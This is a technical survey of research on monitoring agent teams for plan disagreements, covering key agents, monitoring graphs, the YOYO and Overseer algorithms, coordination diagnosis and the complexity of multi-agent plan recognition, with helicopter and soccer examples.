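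As long as no set becomes empty, removing plans from the sets can only add alarms for the optimistic monitor and remove them for the pessimistic one. Removing false plans helps the optimistic monitor find disagreements it would have missed and helps the pessimistic monitor avoid false alarms. Removing a true plan, however, can cause the error that each monitor's theorem rules out.

Completeness guarantees soundness, but an incomplete set does not always cause an error. If all three pilots flew off to search for a missing helicopter under a plan that was not in the library, the observer would hold {F, W} for the scout and {F, J} for each attacker. None of these sets would contain the true plan, but all three would contain F, so the optimistic monitor would correctly report no disagreement.

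The theorems also depend on the team being simple, meaning that all its members are supposed to share the same plan. The soccer teams that Kaminka and Tambe built had separate sub-teams for attack, midfield, defence and goalkeeping, each with its own plan. A monitor for such a team should require agreement only within each sub-team, because one that required all eleven players to share a plan would report a disagreement throughout normal play.

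### Agents that must not share a plan

Sometimes agents fail by executing the same plan. In one ModSAF tactic, helicopters hide behind a hill, rise above it to fire missiles and then hide again, and in some versions no two of them may fire at once. Similarly, a soccer attacker that selects the defenders' plan has in effect left its sub-team.

Kaminka and Tambe call this relationship *mutual exclusion* and prove that it reverses the two guarantees. With complete sets of hypotheses, choosing the lowest coherence is sound, and choosing the highest is complete. If every agent has a different plan, the true combination has a coherence of 1, so a monitor that chooses the lowest coherence must also choose a combination with that value. It finds no shared plan and raises no alarm. If two agents share a plan, the true combination has a coherence above 1. A monitor that chooses the highest coherence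 selects a combination at least as coherent, which must also contain a shared plan.

The sound monitor raises an alarm only when it cannot assign each agent a different plan from that agent's set of hypotheses. The complete monitor raises one whenever two agents' sets overlap. Suppose a helicopter about to fire looks the same as one that is still rising, so the monitor holds {rise, fire} for each of two helicopters. The sound monitor raises no alarm because one could be rising while the other fires. The complete monitor raises an alarm because both could be firing.

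The proofs assume that every agent should have a different plan, which is stricter than the missile tactic requires. The tactic forbids only firing together, so two helicopters may hide at the same time. Lindner, Kalech and Kaminka developed a more general test that can express such rules in *Detecting Coordination Failures by Observing Groups*. The designer specifies which combinations of states are allowed, and the monitor raises an alarm only if no allowed combination fits the observations.

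One example is a shop with six workers, each of whom can be in one of eight states, such as selling, guarding or taking a break. There are 8⁶ = 262,144 possible combinations of states, too many to list by hand. The designer instead uses grids with a row for each worker and a column for each state, and marks the allowed states in each row. One grid covers the times when the guard is on a break or talking to the manager. The storekeeper must then stand guard, while the manager and the cashier each have two allowed states and the two sellers have four each. This grid allows 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 combinations.

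While the shop is running, the monitor makes a similar grid of the states that fit each worker's behaviour and compares it with each of the designer's grids. If any worker's row has no mark that appears in both grids, the observations do not fit that designer's grid. The monitor raises an alarm if they fit none of the designer's grids.

A single grid treats the workers independently, so it takes two grids to represent the rule that either the guard or the storekeeper should stand guard, but not both. The optimistic test for the helicopters would take four grids, one for each plan, with only that plan's column marked. The rule against firing together would take one grid per helicopter, allowing that helicopter any plan and the others any plan except firing.

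For rules built from alternative grids, computation time grows in proportion to the number of agents, states and grids. The method is fast if a rule needs only a few grids. A rule that requires several conditions at once can multiply the number of grids, because the monitor has to combine every alternative for one condition with every alternative for the others.

### Finding the cause

Once a monitor has detected a disagreement, Kaminka and Tambe's system looks for the cause by comparing the agents' beliefs to find one on which they differ. RESL infers these beliefs from the starting and stopping conditions of the agents' plans.

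The attacker that missed the way-point sees that the other attacker has landed. A pilot stops following F if it detects the way-point, sees the enemy or receives an order to halt. The monitoring attacker is still following F, so it believes that none of these has happened. If its teammate is following W, the teammate must believe that they have reached the way-point and that the scout has not yet called. Their beliefs contradict each other only about the way-point, so the diagnosis is that they disagree about whether they have reached it. The monitoring attacker can accept its teammate's belief and land, or it can negotiate.

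The contradiction does not show which pilot is right. In their earlier paper, Kaminka and Tambe warn that two agents might each adopt the other's plan and still disagree. They also point out that a disagreement may have many explanations, since an agent may have stopped one plan and started another for any combination of several reasons. Their system discards self-contradictory explanations and prefers those that involve the fewest beliefs.

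An agent can correctly detect a disagreement and still misdiagnose it. If the attacker had chosen H for its landed teammate, it would have inferred that it had missed an order from headquarters to halt. In the radio experiment, the scout's wrong guess of H had the same effect, although the scout diagnosed the other two disagreements correctly. In Kaminka and Tambe's tests, diagnosis failed whenever the chosen hypothesis was wrong, even if that hypothesis had been good enough for detection.

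In Case 2 of the way-point experiment, two of the three pilots had detected the way-point. The monitoring attacker had not, and the hypothesis it chose wrongly implied that the scout had not either, so it would have thought it was in the majority when it was alone. Kalech and Kaminka (2008), in *Coordination Diagnostic Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents*, suggest that the more teammates contradict an agent, the more likely that agent is to be wrong. An attacker that applied this rule to its mistaken hypothesis would have blamed the wrong pilot.

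### Asking teammates what they believe

Later methods rely less on guesswork because the diagnosing agent can ask questions. Kalech and Kaminka (2007) write in *On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents* that the earlier method often fails, and that their algorithms succeed on the examples where it failed.

A diagnosing agent can collect its teammates' beliefs in two ways. In *reporting*, every agent sends it all their relevant beliefs. In *querying*, the diagnosing agent first works out which plans fit each teammate's behaviour and which beliefs could have led to those plans. It then asks only the questions it needs to decide between them. Suppose an agent would start a certain plan if it saw the enemy or received an order. When it starts the plan, it may have seen the enemy, received an order, or both. If it answers that it received no order, it must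 have seen the enemy, so the diagnosing agent does not have to ask about that.

In tests, querying cut the number of messages by more than half, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of beliefs. Having a single agent make the diagnosis also greatly reduced the number of messages. But for detecting disagreement, a team can send fewer messages if its members share the monitoring.

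Kalech and Kaminka (2005), in *Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures*, studied a more general form of the problem, with rules that require agents to act together and rules that forbid it. They proved that this diagnosis problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Kalech, Kaminka and colleagues (2006), in *Diagnosis of Multi-Robot Coordination Failures Using Distributed CSP Algorithms*, had a team of robots share the search for a diagnosis. A systematic search that backtracks from dead ends was faster and more accurate than one that makes random local changes. This surprised them because random search usually does better on similar problems.

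The number of messages also grows with the team. In simulated ModSAF teams of 150 pilots, a diagnosis took about 160 messages with querying and 460 with reporting. Kalech and Kaminka (2008) therefore group agents that have the same role and current plan. The diagnosing agent asks every teammate for its current plan, then asks about the beliefs of one representative from each group. With two roles and four plans, there are at most eight groups, however large the team. In these tests, grouping needed fewer messages than querying, and its running time grew much more slowly than the other methods' did.

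The benefit of grouping depends on having many more agents than groups. In an artificial test with nine roles and nine plans, which allows up to 81 groups, both reporting and querying were faster than grouping for teams of up to 132 agents. Grouping also assumes that agents with the same role and plan have the same relevant beliefs. This would be false if one attacker had stopped flying the route because it detected the way-point and another because it saw the enemy. Kalech and Kaminka consider such cases rare, and none occurred in their experiments.

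The agents' answers to questions can also show that they agree and that the alarm was false. But the method assumes that agents answer truthfully and that communication works during the diagnosis. An attacker that missed the scout's call because its radio had failed would miss the scout's questions too. The scout would then have to infer the attacker's beliefs from its behaviour, and a helicopter sitting on the ground would still fit both W and H.

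## Monitoring large teams: whom to watch and how to store the hypotheses

A single observer that relies only on its sets of matching plans cannot both catch every disagreement and avoid false alarms, but a team can if its members share the monitoring. In the way-point experiment, the monitoring attacker missed two of the six disagreements because it could not tell whether the scout was following F (fly the route) or W (wait at the point). When Kaminka and Tambe repeated the eight cases with the scout as the monitor, the scout detected all six disagreements and raised no false alarms, because an attacker flies under F and lands under W.

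The scout, too, can miss disagreements. An attacker sits on the ground under both W and H (ordered halt), so if the scout is following W and an attacker wrongly believes that headquarters has ordered a halt, the scout sees nothing wrong. The attacker notices the disagreement instead, because it sees the scout flying on, which rules out H.

The members of a team of three can all watch each other, but in a team of hundreds, most members cannot see most of the others, and the number of team hypotheses becomes enormous. Both problems depend on which agents' behaviour is useful for an observer to watch.

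### Key agents

Agent B is a *key agent* for plans P and Q if no observer could confuse its behaviour under P with its behaviour under Q. In the notation for matching hypotheses, this means that for every observer A,

M(A, B/P) ∩ M(A, B/Q) = ∅.

For the helicopters, the key agents for each pair of plans follow from who flies and who lands:

| | W: wait at the point | H: ordered halt | J: join the scout |
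|---|---|---|---|
| F: fly the route | attackers | attackers and scout | scout |
| W: wait at the point | – | scout | attackers and scout |
| H: ordered halt | – | – | attackers |

Kaminka and Tambe's table lists only the attackers as key agents for F and H. But they describe the scout as flying under F and landing under H, so it is a key agent for that pair too.

An agent is a key agent only for particular pairs of plans. An attacker, for example, is a key agent for F and W but not for W and H. A key agent's plan can also remain ambiguous, since an observer who sees a landed attacker still has two possible plans to consider.

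A team's set of plans is *observably partitioned* if every pair of plans has at least one key agent. The helicopter plans meet this condition only because of the scout, without which neither F and J nor W and H would have a key agent. Kaminka and Tambe consider the condition easy to design for, because team members usually have different roles, which usually look different to an observer.

Key agents matter because when a member follows P and a key agent for P and Q follows Q, the member always detects the disagreement. If the key agent were following P, the member's set of hypotheses about it would include P, because the monitoring is complete. The set the member holds when the key agent follows Q shares no hypotheses with that set, so it does not contain P. The member knows that its own plan is P, so it can conclude that the two agents are following different plans.

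This detection may work in only one direction. If the scout is following F and an attacker is following W, the scout notices the mismatch because the attacker has landed, but the attacker doesn't because the scout would be flying in either case.

### Why shared monitoring catches every disagreement

Kaminka and Tambe's Theorem 4 says that a team's detection is both sound and complete under these conditions:

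- The team is simple, so all its members should be following the same plan.
- Its plans are observably partitioned.
- Every member watches all the key agents, with complete sets of hypotheses.
- Every member makes the optimistic choice, raising an alarm only if no plan is common to all the sets it holds.

Soundness follows from the earlier result for a single optimistic monitor, since no member ever raises a false alarm. For completeness, suppose that agent *a* is following P and agent *b* is following Q. The plans are observably partitioned, so P and Q have a key agent, *k*. There are three cases:

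1. If *k* is following P, then *b* detects a disagreement with it.
2. If *k* is following Q, then *a* detects a disagreement with it.
3. If *k* is following some other plan R, its behaviour under R cannot be confused with its behaviour under both P and Q. If it differs from P, *a* detects the disagreement, and if it differs from Q, *b* does.

At least one member therefore always notices, but the theorem does not identify which one. That member still has to alert its teammates or change its own plan.

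The third case relies on an assumption of symmetry that is not stated in the proof published in 2000. Kaminka and Bowling made it explicit in 2002, and Kaminka did so again in 2009. Symmetry means that if an agent's sets under two plans overlap, both sets contain both plans. Suppose that *k* could be confused under R and P, and also under R and Q. By symmetry, R would be in *k*'s sets for both P and Q, so those sets would overlap and *k* would not be a key agent for P and Q.

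Without symmetry, the theorem can fail. Consider three agents that all watch one another:

| Agent | Set under P | Set under Q | Set under R | Plan it is following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | {P} | {Q} | {P, Q, R} | R |
| b | {P} | {P, Q, R} | {R} | Q |
| c | {P, Q, R} | {Q} | {R} | P |

Every set contains the true plan, so monitoring is complete. Agent *a* is a key agent for P and Q, *b* for P and R, and *c* for Q and R, so the plans are observably partitioned. But each agent is following the one plan under which its behavior matches all three. Each agent therefore finds its own plan in both of its teammates' sets, and none raises an alarm even though all three are following different plans.

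Symmetry holds automatically if each plan always looks the same from outside and the observer keeps every plan with that appearance. This is true of the four helicopter plans. Symmetry can fail when a plan allows several kinds of behaviour. For example, if a pilot searching for a missing helicopter may either fly or land, a landed attacker following W would also fit the search plan, but an attacker searching from the air would not fit W.

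Kaminka calls symmetry a strong assumption. In the earlier counterexample, B's set is {P, R} when B follows P and {Q, R} when B follows Q, and B is not a key agent for P and Q. An observer following P would still detect a disagreement when B follows Q, because P is not in {Q, R}. An observer that ignored B for not being a key agent would miss this disagreement.

If a pair of plans has no key agent, two team members can follow different plans and both conclude that they agree. Two attackers without a scout could do this with W and H. Kaminka and Tambe suggest that designers look for such pairs in advance and schedule a message at the points where they matter. Alternatively, an agent could work out during the mission which plans a teammate might infer from its behaviour, to recognise when it might be misunderstood. Any agent can also become a key agent by announcing its current plan. The team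 then needs messages only for the pairs of plans that its members cannot tell apart from behaviour.

### Which members need to see each other

Theorem 4 requires every member to watch every key agent, which is often impossible in a large team. To find out how much watching is necessary, Kaminka and Bowling use a *monitoring graph*. Each member is a node, and an arrow runs from A to B if A can monitor B, for example by line of sight or radio contact. The graph is connected if, ignoring the direction of the arrows, there is a path between any two members.

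A team whose graph is not connected can have disagreements that nobody detects. Kaminka and Bowling give the case of a single agent that watches no one and that no one watches. The same thing happens when two larger groups have no contact and each agrees within itself but not with the other, because every observer finds the teammates it watches in agreement.

Connection is also sufficient if every observer knows exactly which plan each agent it watches is following. Any path between two agents with different plans must include two neighbours whose plans differ, and one of them watches the other. A team of 100 would then need only 99 links. This argument fails when behaviour is ambiguous, because a watcher may not notice that its neighbour's plan differs from its own.

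A single member monitoring the whole team can save effort by ignoring agents that are never key. Kaminka proved that it will still detect every disagreement it would have found by watching everyone. A monitor following plan P raises an alarm only if some teammate's set lacks P. By symmetry, that teammate must be a key agent for P and whatever plan it is following. Any other agent's set contains P, so watching it could not trigger an alarm.

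For example, a monitor would not need to watch a tanker aircraft that circled over the base under all four helicopter plans. It could not skip any of the three helicopters in the original team, because each is a key agent for some pair of plans. A single monitor is still sound but incomplete, however many key agents it watches.

When all the members share the monitoring, Kaminka and Bowling reduce the number of links further. For any pair of plans that includes the one a member is following, a member that is not a key agent for the pair has to watch only one of the pair's key agents. The key agents for each pair must all watch one another. If the other conditions of Theorem 4 hold, detection is still sound and complete.

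Suppose 10 members of a team of 100 are key agents for a pair of plans. Under Theorem 4, each of the other 90 members watches all 10 key agents, and each key agent watches the other 9, for a total of 990 links. Under the newer condition, the other 90 members need one link each and the key agents still need 90 links among them, for a total of 180.

Kaminka and Bowling prove this result over several pages by induction on the size of the team. A shorter argument takes two steps.

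First, suppose that *a* is following P, *k* is following R, and *k* is a key agent for P and R. Then some agent must raise an alarm. If *a* is also a key agent for P and R, it watches *k* and notices the difference. If not, it watches some key agent *m* for that pair. If *m* is *k*, *a* notices the difference. Otherwise, by symmetry, *m*'s present behaviour cannot be mistaken for both its behaviour under P and its behaviour under R. Either *a* notices that it differs from P, or *k* notices that it differs from R, because *k* and *m* watch each other.

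Suppose that *a* is following P and *b* is following Q, and let *k* be a key agent for P and Q. By symmetry, *k* is also a key agent for its own current plan and at least one of P and Q. The first step therefore applies to *k* and either *a* or *b*, so some agent raises an alarm.

### What soccer players can see

Kaminka and Bowling tested how often monitoring graphs meet their condition in practice by reconstructing who could see whom in thousands of situations from simulated soccer games. The condition held in about 5% of them. A player typically saw only two or three key agents, so the key agents could rarely all watch one another.

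In the main soccer example, the whole team switches between two plans when the referee sends a message. Under "interrupt", the players stand still at their home positions, and under "play" they play freely. A player who misses the message continues with the old plan. Since every player behaves differently under the two plans, all eleven are key agents, and the condition would require each player to watch all the others.

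Kaminka and Bowling conjectured that far fewer links would be enough. Under their conjecture, a member that is not a key agent for a pair still watches one that is, but each key agent needs a link, in either direction, with only one other key agent for the same pair. This would have covered more than 70% of the soccer situations. Kaminka repeated the conjecture as an open question in 2009, and no proof or refutation seems to have appeared since.

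As worded, the conjecture is false. A counterexample is four soccer players in two pairs, where each player watches only their partner. Every player is linked to one other key agent, as the conjecture requires, but if one pair stops for the referee and the other plays on, nobody notices the difference.

Kaminka and Bowling may have meant to exclude such cases. Kaminka calls it the "spanning-tree" conjecture, which suggests that the links should connect all the key agents. But the conjecture fails even with that requirement added. Here, each of three agents watches one other:

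| Agent | Plan it is following | Plans under which it looks the same | Agent it watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | P | P and Q | b |
| b | R | P and R | c |
| c | Q | Q and R | a |

Monitoring is complete and symmetric. Each pair of plans has two linked key agents: *b* and *c* for P and Q, *a* and *c* for P and R, and *a* and *b* for Q and R. Each agent's behaviour does not distinguish its own plan from one other plan, and the agent watches a key agent for that pair. All the conditions hold, and the graph is connected.

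Agent *a* is following P and sees that *b* could be following P or R, so it raises no alarm. For the same reason, *b* finds nothing wrong with *c*, and *c* finds nothing wrong with *a*, even though all three are following different plans. The proved condition would require the links to run in both directions, and any one of the extra links would expose the disagreement. For instance, *a* would see that *c* could be following only Q or R.

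The 70% figure is therefore not a general guarantee, though it could still hold for the choice between "interrupt" and "play". If observers can always tell from a player's behaviour which of these two plans it is following, they have exact knowledge, and detection is guaranteed whenever the graph is connected, meaning that lines of sight join up the whole team. In practice, a goalkeeper waiting for the ball during play might look much like one waiting for the referee.

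Soccer players can also reduce disagreements by exchanging messages or by following the game more closely. Kaminka and Tambe measured how long sub-teams of three players took to return to agreement after one of them changed plans, using the players' recorded plans rather than plan recognition. In games of 6,000 time steps, the defenders in their 1997 team took an average of 57.5 steps without messages and 6.8 with them. The 1998 team's defenders took 13.0 steps without messages and 4.0 with them. Kaminka and Tambe think the 1998 team depended less on messages because its players perceived the game better, which helped each of them choose the right plan independently.

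### One plan tree for the whole team

Once a monitor has chosen whom to watch, it still has to process the observations. RESL keeps a separate copy of the plan tree for each agent, and choosing the most coherent team hypothesis can require searching a huge number of combinations of individual plans. With a library of four plans, only four of these combinations have all the agents sharing a plan, regardless of team size.

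Kaminka and Bowling's algorithm YOYO stores only the hypotheses in which teammates agree and reports a disagreement when none of these hypotheses fits the observations. It is simpler than YOYO*, a related probabilistic method that tracks a team using its messages.

YOYO uses two trees. One is a single plan tree for the whole team, in which each plan is labeled with the team or sub-team that may execute it. The other is a tree of teams, with the whole team at the root, sub-teams such as soccer defenders below it, and individual agents at the bottom. Each team or agent has pointers to the plans it may be following.

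The algorithm handles a set of observations as follows:

1. For each observed agent, tag the plans that fit its behaviour as matching and those that do not as not matching. One plan can receive both tags from different agents. Point the agent's node to the plans that match.
2. Pass the tags up the plan tree. Where a plan belongs to a larger team than the plan below it, add a pointer from the larger team.
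3. Check each team. If every plan it points to has both tags, report a disagreement.

Suppose a defender is following "interrupt" and sees a forward run towards the opponents' goal. Because the defender knows its own plan, YOYO tags "interrupt" as matching and "play" as not matching. The forward's run fits "attack", which is part of "play", so YOYO also tags "play" as matching and "interrupt" as not matching. Both plans now have conflicting tags for the team as a whole, and YOYO reports a disagreement.

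If the defender had been following "defend", another part of "play", the players would not have disagreed, because "attack" and "defend" belong to different sub-teams and both players would have agreed on "play". YOYO can therefore use the tree of teams to monitor teams whose sub-teams have different plans, a case that the theorems about simple teams don't cover.

The same tags can describe the helicopters. In a trouble-free run, the scout flies on and both attackers land. In the way-point failure, one attacker flies on as well:

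| Plan | Tags in the trouble-free run | Tags in the way-point failure |
|---|---|---|
| F | both | both |
| W | matching only | both |
| H | both | both |
| J | not matching only | both |

In the trouble-free run, W fits all three helicopters, so they may agree. In the way-point failure, every plan conflicts with at least one helicopter's behaviour.

YOYO must also record when it added each tag, because it processes observations one at a time, even if they arrive together. Without these times, a later observation could overwrite a tag that should have conflicted with it.

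### Speed, and what the shared tree leaves out

Kaminka and Bowling's analysis gives YOYO a worst-case running time proportional to *N* × *L*² for *N* agents and a plan tree with *L* plans. Matching the observations takes up to *N* × *L* steps, and the final check takes about the same. Passing tags through the tree takes the most time, because each of the *L* plans may trigger a search of the whole tree for each team. Running time therefore grows linearly with the number of agents, but a larger plan library can slow YOYO considerably.

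YOYO also uses less storage than RESL. With 3,000 agents and 100 plans, RESL's separate trees contain 300,000 plans in total. YOYO needs a single plan tree and a tree of teams with just over 3,000 nodes, plus the pointers between them.

Kaminka and Bowling compared the two methods on randomly generated observations, using 30 problems for each team size. For 3,000 agents, RESL took an average of 400 to 650 seconds on ambiguous versions of the ModSAF and soccer libraries, while YOYO took less than half a second. On a simplified soccer library without ambiguity, RESL's time grew only in proportion to the number of agents, and in Kaminka's later tests it was almost as fast as YOYO. Most of the difference therefore came from how RESL handled multiple hypotheses rather than from the separate trees.

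Kaminka gives the worst case for RESL as *L*ᴺ, the number of team hypotheses if every plan could match every agent. Listing them all takes exponential time, but the optimistic test only checks for a plan common to all the agents' sets, which takes at most about *N* × *L* checks. YOYO's tags perform essentially the same test, since a plan without a "not matching" tag fits every observed agent.

The RESL program in the experiments cannot have listed every combination either. If each of 3,000 agents had just two matching plans, there would be 2³⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 904 digits. YOYO was much faster than that particular program. Neither paper reports times for a version of RESL that tests for agreement by intersecting the sets, so the papers don't show how YOYO would compare with that version.

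YOYO is compact because it discards information about individual agents. In the way-point failure, all four plans have both tags, but the plan tree doesn't record which helicopter produced them. YOYO can therefore report that the team disagrees, but not which agents are involved or how widely they are split. RESL's separate sets would show {W, H} for the landed attacker and {F, J} for the other, which is the information a diagnosis starts from.

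YOYO supports only the optimistic test. RESL's sets also allow the pessimistic test, which suits a monitor that must not miss a disagreement. YOYO also requires the membership of each sub-team to be specified in advance. It assumes a fixed plan tree, though Kaminka points out that a large system may have to change its plans as agents join or leave.

A monitor can still use YOYO for routine checking and collect details about individuals only after an alarm. Kalech and Kaminka, in *Diagnosing a Team of Agents*, suggest using Kaminka and Bowling's detection methods to trigger their own diagnosis. The diagnosis starts by asking every teammate for its current plan, which shows how the team has split and takes about one message per agent. In their tests, starting this way took fewer messages and less computing time than inferring each teammate's plan from its behaviour.

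## Inferring team plans from messages and when team membership is unknown

The monitoring described so far relies on observing how agents behave and knowing which agents form a team. Someone monitoring a team of programs on distant computers may see only the messages the programs exchange. An analyst watching surveillance video may see every movement without knowing who is working with whom. Both observers need extra assumptions about teamwork to make up for the missing information.

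### Overhearing a team's messages

Kaminka and colleagues wrote a program called Overseer to track the evacuation team using its ordinary messages. Eight of the 11 agents were simulated helicopter pilots. The others planned routes, looked up threats and took instructions from a human commander. The program that coordinated them contained about 40 team plans and named the team or sub-team responsible for each. The whole team carried out "evacuate", for example, but only the transport helicopters carried out "transport operations".

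The messages announced that a plan had started or ended. To avoid overloading the network, the coordination software sent them only for some plans, so there was about one message for every 20 changes in the agents' states. RESL and YOYO look for the visible effects of each plan, but Overseer had to allow for agents that changed plans without sending a message.

Even a truthful message can be ambiguous. The plan "land troops" occurs twice in the evacuation, once for picking people up and once for dropping them off, so a message that it has started could refer to either one. A message that a plan has ended may not show what the agent will do next.

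### What silence implies

For each plan, Overseer keeps the probability that the agent is carrying it out and the probability that the agent has finished it and is waiting to start the next one. Each lowest-level plan has an average duration of *d* time steps. Overseer assumes that the chance of finishing in any one step is 1 − e^(−1/d), however long the agent has already been at it. Two more numbers, which designers can estimate from earlier runs, describe each possible change from plan X to plan Y:

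- *p*(X→Y), the probability that an agent that finishes X goes on to Y
- *m*(X→Y), the probability that the agent sends a message when it makes this change

If a time step passes without a message, Overseer moves this much probability from a lowest-level plan X to Y:

P(X under way) × (1 − e^(−1/d)) × p(X→Y) × (1 − m(X→Y))

The share that should have come with a message goes to "finished X and waiting" instead. Suppose a pilot flies a route for ten time steps on average and then always lands. After ten silent steps, the probabilities depend on how often pilots announce the landing (the figures assume that the landing itself takes longer than this):

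| Chance of an announcement | Still flying | Finished and waiting | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0 |

If pilots never announce the landing, it is the best guess by this time. If they always do, the silence rules it out.

When a message announces the start of Y, Overseer finds every place in the plan tree where Y occurs. It gives each place this weight, summed over the plans X that can come just before it:

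Σ P(finished X and waiting) × p(X→Y) × m(X→Y)

Overseer then scales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the agent has a probability of 0.6 of waiting to land for the pick-up and 0.2 of waiting to land for the drop-off, and the other numbers are equal for both plans. After the message, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Overseer handles a message that X has ended similarly, except that it divides the probability among the plans that can follow X.

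These updates take time proportional to the number of plans and links in the tree. A general-purpose Bayesian network for the same plans could need time exponential in the square of the number of plans. Overseer is faster because it ignores how an agent arrived at its current plan.

Kaminka and colleagues first ran a separate model for each agent, using only that agent's messages. On average, the most likely hypothesis was right less than 4% of the time. Durations varied widely, and the agents sent too few messages to correct errors in the estimates. A flight could take 15 seconds or almost two minutes, depending on the route. If the route planner crashed, the other agents waited a long time before concluding that it had failed.

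### Using the rules of teamwork

If an observer assumes that a team is coordinating successfully, it can use a message from one member to infer what the others are doing too. If one transport helicopter announces that it has begun "transport operations", the other transports should be doing the same. This plan is part of "landing zone manoeuvres", which the transports share with their escorts, so the escorts should have begun their own part, "escort operations".

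Teamwork rules also make messages easier to predict. An observer usually cannot tell which helicopter will find the stranded civilians, but it can expect whichever one does to report their location. Until a helicopter reports it, the observer can infer that the team has not reached that stage. Overseer therefore predicts that at least one member will send a message at a given change of plan, without having to predict which.

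Kaminka and colleagues obtained these predictions by recording which plans the agents announced and whether they announced the start or the end. They did not need to reproduce how the coordination software calculated when a message was worth sending. Predictions recorded in one run substantially reduced the number of hypotheses in other runs.

YOYO* combines these ideas in a single plan tree for the whole team. Each probability refers to the team or sub-team responsible for a plan, and *m* becomes the probability that at least one member of that team or sub-team will send a message. If one team must choose between two sub-plans, the sub-plans split the parent plan's probability. If the sub-plans belong to different sub-teams, each has the parent's full probability. For example, if "landing zone manoeuvres" has a probability of 0.8, then "transport operations" and "escort operations" each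 have a probability of 0.8.

When a message arrives, YOYO* updates the sender's plan, then the parent plan, and then the other sub-teams' plans below that parent. It repeats this up to the top of the tree, and the alternating up and down steps give the method its name. In *Monitoring Deployed Agent Teams*, Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) counted 66 plan nodes in the tree shared by the team, compared with 726 in separate trees for the 11 agents. Each further agent adds one node to YOYO*'s tree of teams, instead of the 66 that a separate plan tree would add.

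The shared tree cannot represent a disagreement within a team. If one transport helicopter misses a message and flies on, YOYO* still assigns it the same team plan as the other transports, so the true combination of plans is missing from the hypotheses. YOYO* can detect some of these failures when an agent announces a plan that does not fit the team's supposed state, but not when an agent strays silently. The method is therefore better suited to showing an operator how far a mission has progressed than to checking whether the team agrees.

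### Results from the evacuation runs

Kaminka and colleagues tested Overseer on ten runs of 10 to 20 minutes. At 22 to 45 points in each run, they compared the most likely hypothesis with the team's actual state. "Agreement" in the table means considering only hypotheses in which teammates share their team plans:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Durations, with a separate model for each agent | under 4% on average |
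| Agreement | about 15 to 30 points higher |
| Agreement and durations | higher than with agreement alone |
| Agreement and message predictions | higher still in most runs |
| Agreement, durations and message predictions | 72% to 97%, average 84% |

Without the durations, Overseer had to choose at random among the remaining hypotheses. Message predictions were still usually more useful than durations, because they often left only one or two hypotheses, while using durations instead meant choosing among 10 to 20.

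The exceptions were two runs in which more agents crashed or stopped responding. In those runs, durations were more useful than message predictions. Kaminka and colleagues had recorded the predictions during successful runs, so the predictions did not cover the messages agents sent while recovering from a failure. This gap is a serious limitation, because an operator most needs accurate monitoring when something has gone wrong. Using all the information together still gave the best result in every run.

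Kaminka and colleagues also tested what happens when Overseer misses messages. If Overseer assigns a probability of 1 to an announcement and then misses it, its estimate stays at the earlier plan. In three of the runs, they hid a random 10% of messages from Overseer and lowered the probability it assigned to expected messages from 1 to 0.9. Accuracy hardly fell in one run, fell by less than 8 points in another, and fell by slightly more than 10 points in the third, which was one of the runs with many failures.

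For comparison, five people new to the task read printed copies of the messages from the same three runs. They had the plan tree, the team structure and the average durations, and had no time limit. They were right about 60% of the time on average, and less than 70% even in their best run. An expert generally did at least 15 points better. Overseer beat the expert in two runs, but the expert did much better in the third.

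The comparison with novices shows that the task was hard even with full information about the plans. The comparison with an expert is weaker because there was only one, Kaminka, who had helped to build Overseer and knew the test runs. This familiarity probably helped Kaminka, so Overseer's two wins are impressive, but three runs are too few to show that it generally performs as well as an expert.

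### When the observer does not know the teams

Overseer relied on a list of who belonged to each team. Without such a list, the observer must infer both how the agents are divided into teams and which plan each team is following. This problem is called *multi-agent plan recognition*.

Three agents, A, B and C, can be divided in five ways. They may form one team, they may all work alone, or any one of them may work alone while the other two work together. If each team may be following any of four plans, there are 4 hypotheses with one team, 3 × 4² = 48 with two teams and 4³ = 64 with three, which makes 116. The numbers grow quickly:

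| Agents | Possible divisions | Hypotheses with four plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 116 |
| 4 | 15 | 756 |
| 5 | 52 | 5,428 |

Ten agents can be divided in 115,975 ways, even before the observer considers their plans.

An observer who does not know which agents are teammates also has no basis for detecting disagreement between them. In the way-point failure, such an observer could explain the two attackers' behaviour by assuming that they belonged to separate teams, each correctly following its own plan. To detect a disagreement, the observer needs evidence beyond the agents' current plans about who should be working together.

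*Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle, 2010) treats the problem as covering a grid of observed actions, with a row for each time step and a column for each agent. A team plan is a smaller grid that specifies what each member does at each step. The observer has to cover every cell exactly once with plans from the library. If several solutions exist, it prefers the one whose plans have the highest total value, based on values assigned in advance.

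In their example, four agents act for four time steps, which gives 16 cells. Agents 1 and 2 work together during the first step (2 cells), while agent 4 works alone (1 cell). Agents 1, 2 and 4 then form a team for the remaining three steps (9 cells). Agent 3 works alone throughout and carries out the same two-step plan twice (4 cells). The definition therefore allows agents to change teams during the observations.

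Banerjee and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof starts from a standard problem called exact cover. Given a set and a list of its subsets, the task is to choose subsets that together contain each element exactly once. They represent each element by an agent with its own distinctive sequence of actions, and each subset by a team plan for the corresponding agents. Finding teams that account for every agent exactly once then solves exact cover.

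The result holds even if every plan in the library is for a team of three. With a single agent, the same problem takes polynomial time if the library lists every possible sequence of actions. Expanding a tree of plans into such a list can make the library exponentially larger, which is why recognising a single agent's plan from a compact library can also be hard. With many agents, the problem remains hard even when the library is fully written out.

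Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2015), in *The complexity of multi-agent plan recognition*, proved that multi-agent plan recognition takes polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed. If the number can vary, the problem is NP-complete even when the observer sees only one time step. In an earlier paper, *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2011), they found fast methods for some cases in which teams do not change, such as when no team has more than two members.

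### Using timing and team size to rule out plans

Sukthankar and Sycara (2008), in *Hypothesis Pruning and Ranking for Large Plan Recognition Problems*, reduced the search by using the way teams split and merge. Each plan in their library states how many agents it needs to start, and may include points where the team splits into sub-teams or has to recruit more members before continuing. The observer can see a team shrink and some of its former members begin to do something else, but it cannot see the decision to split.

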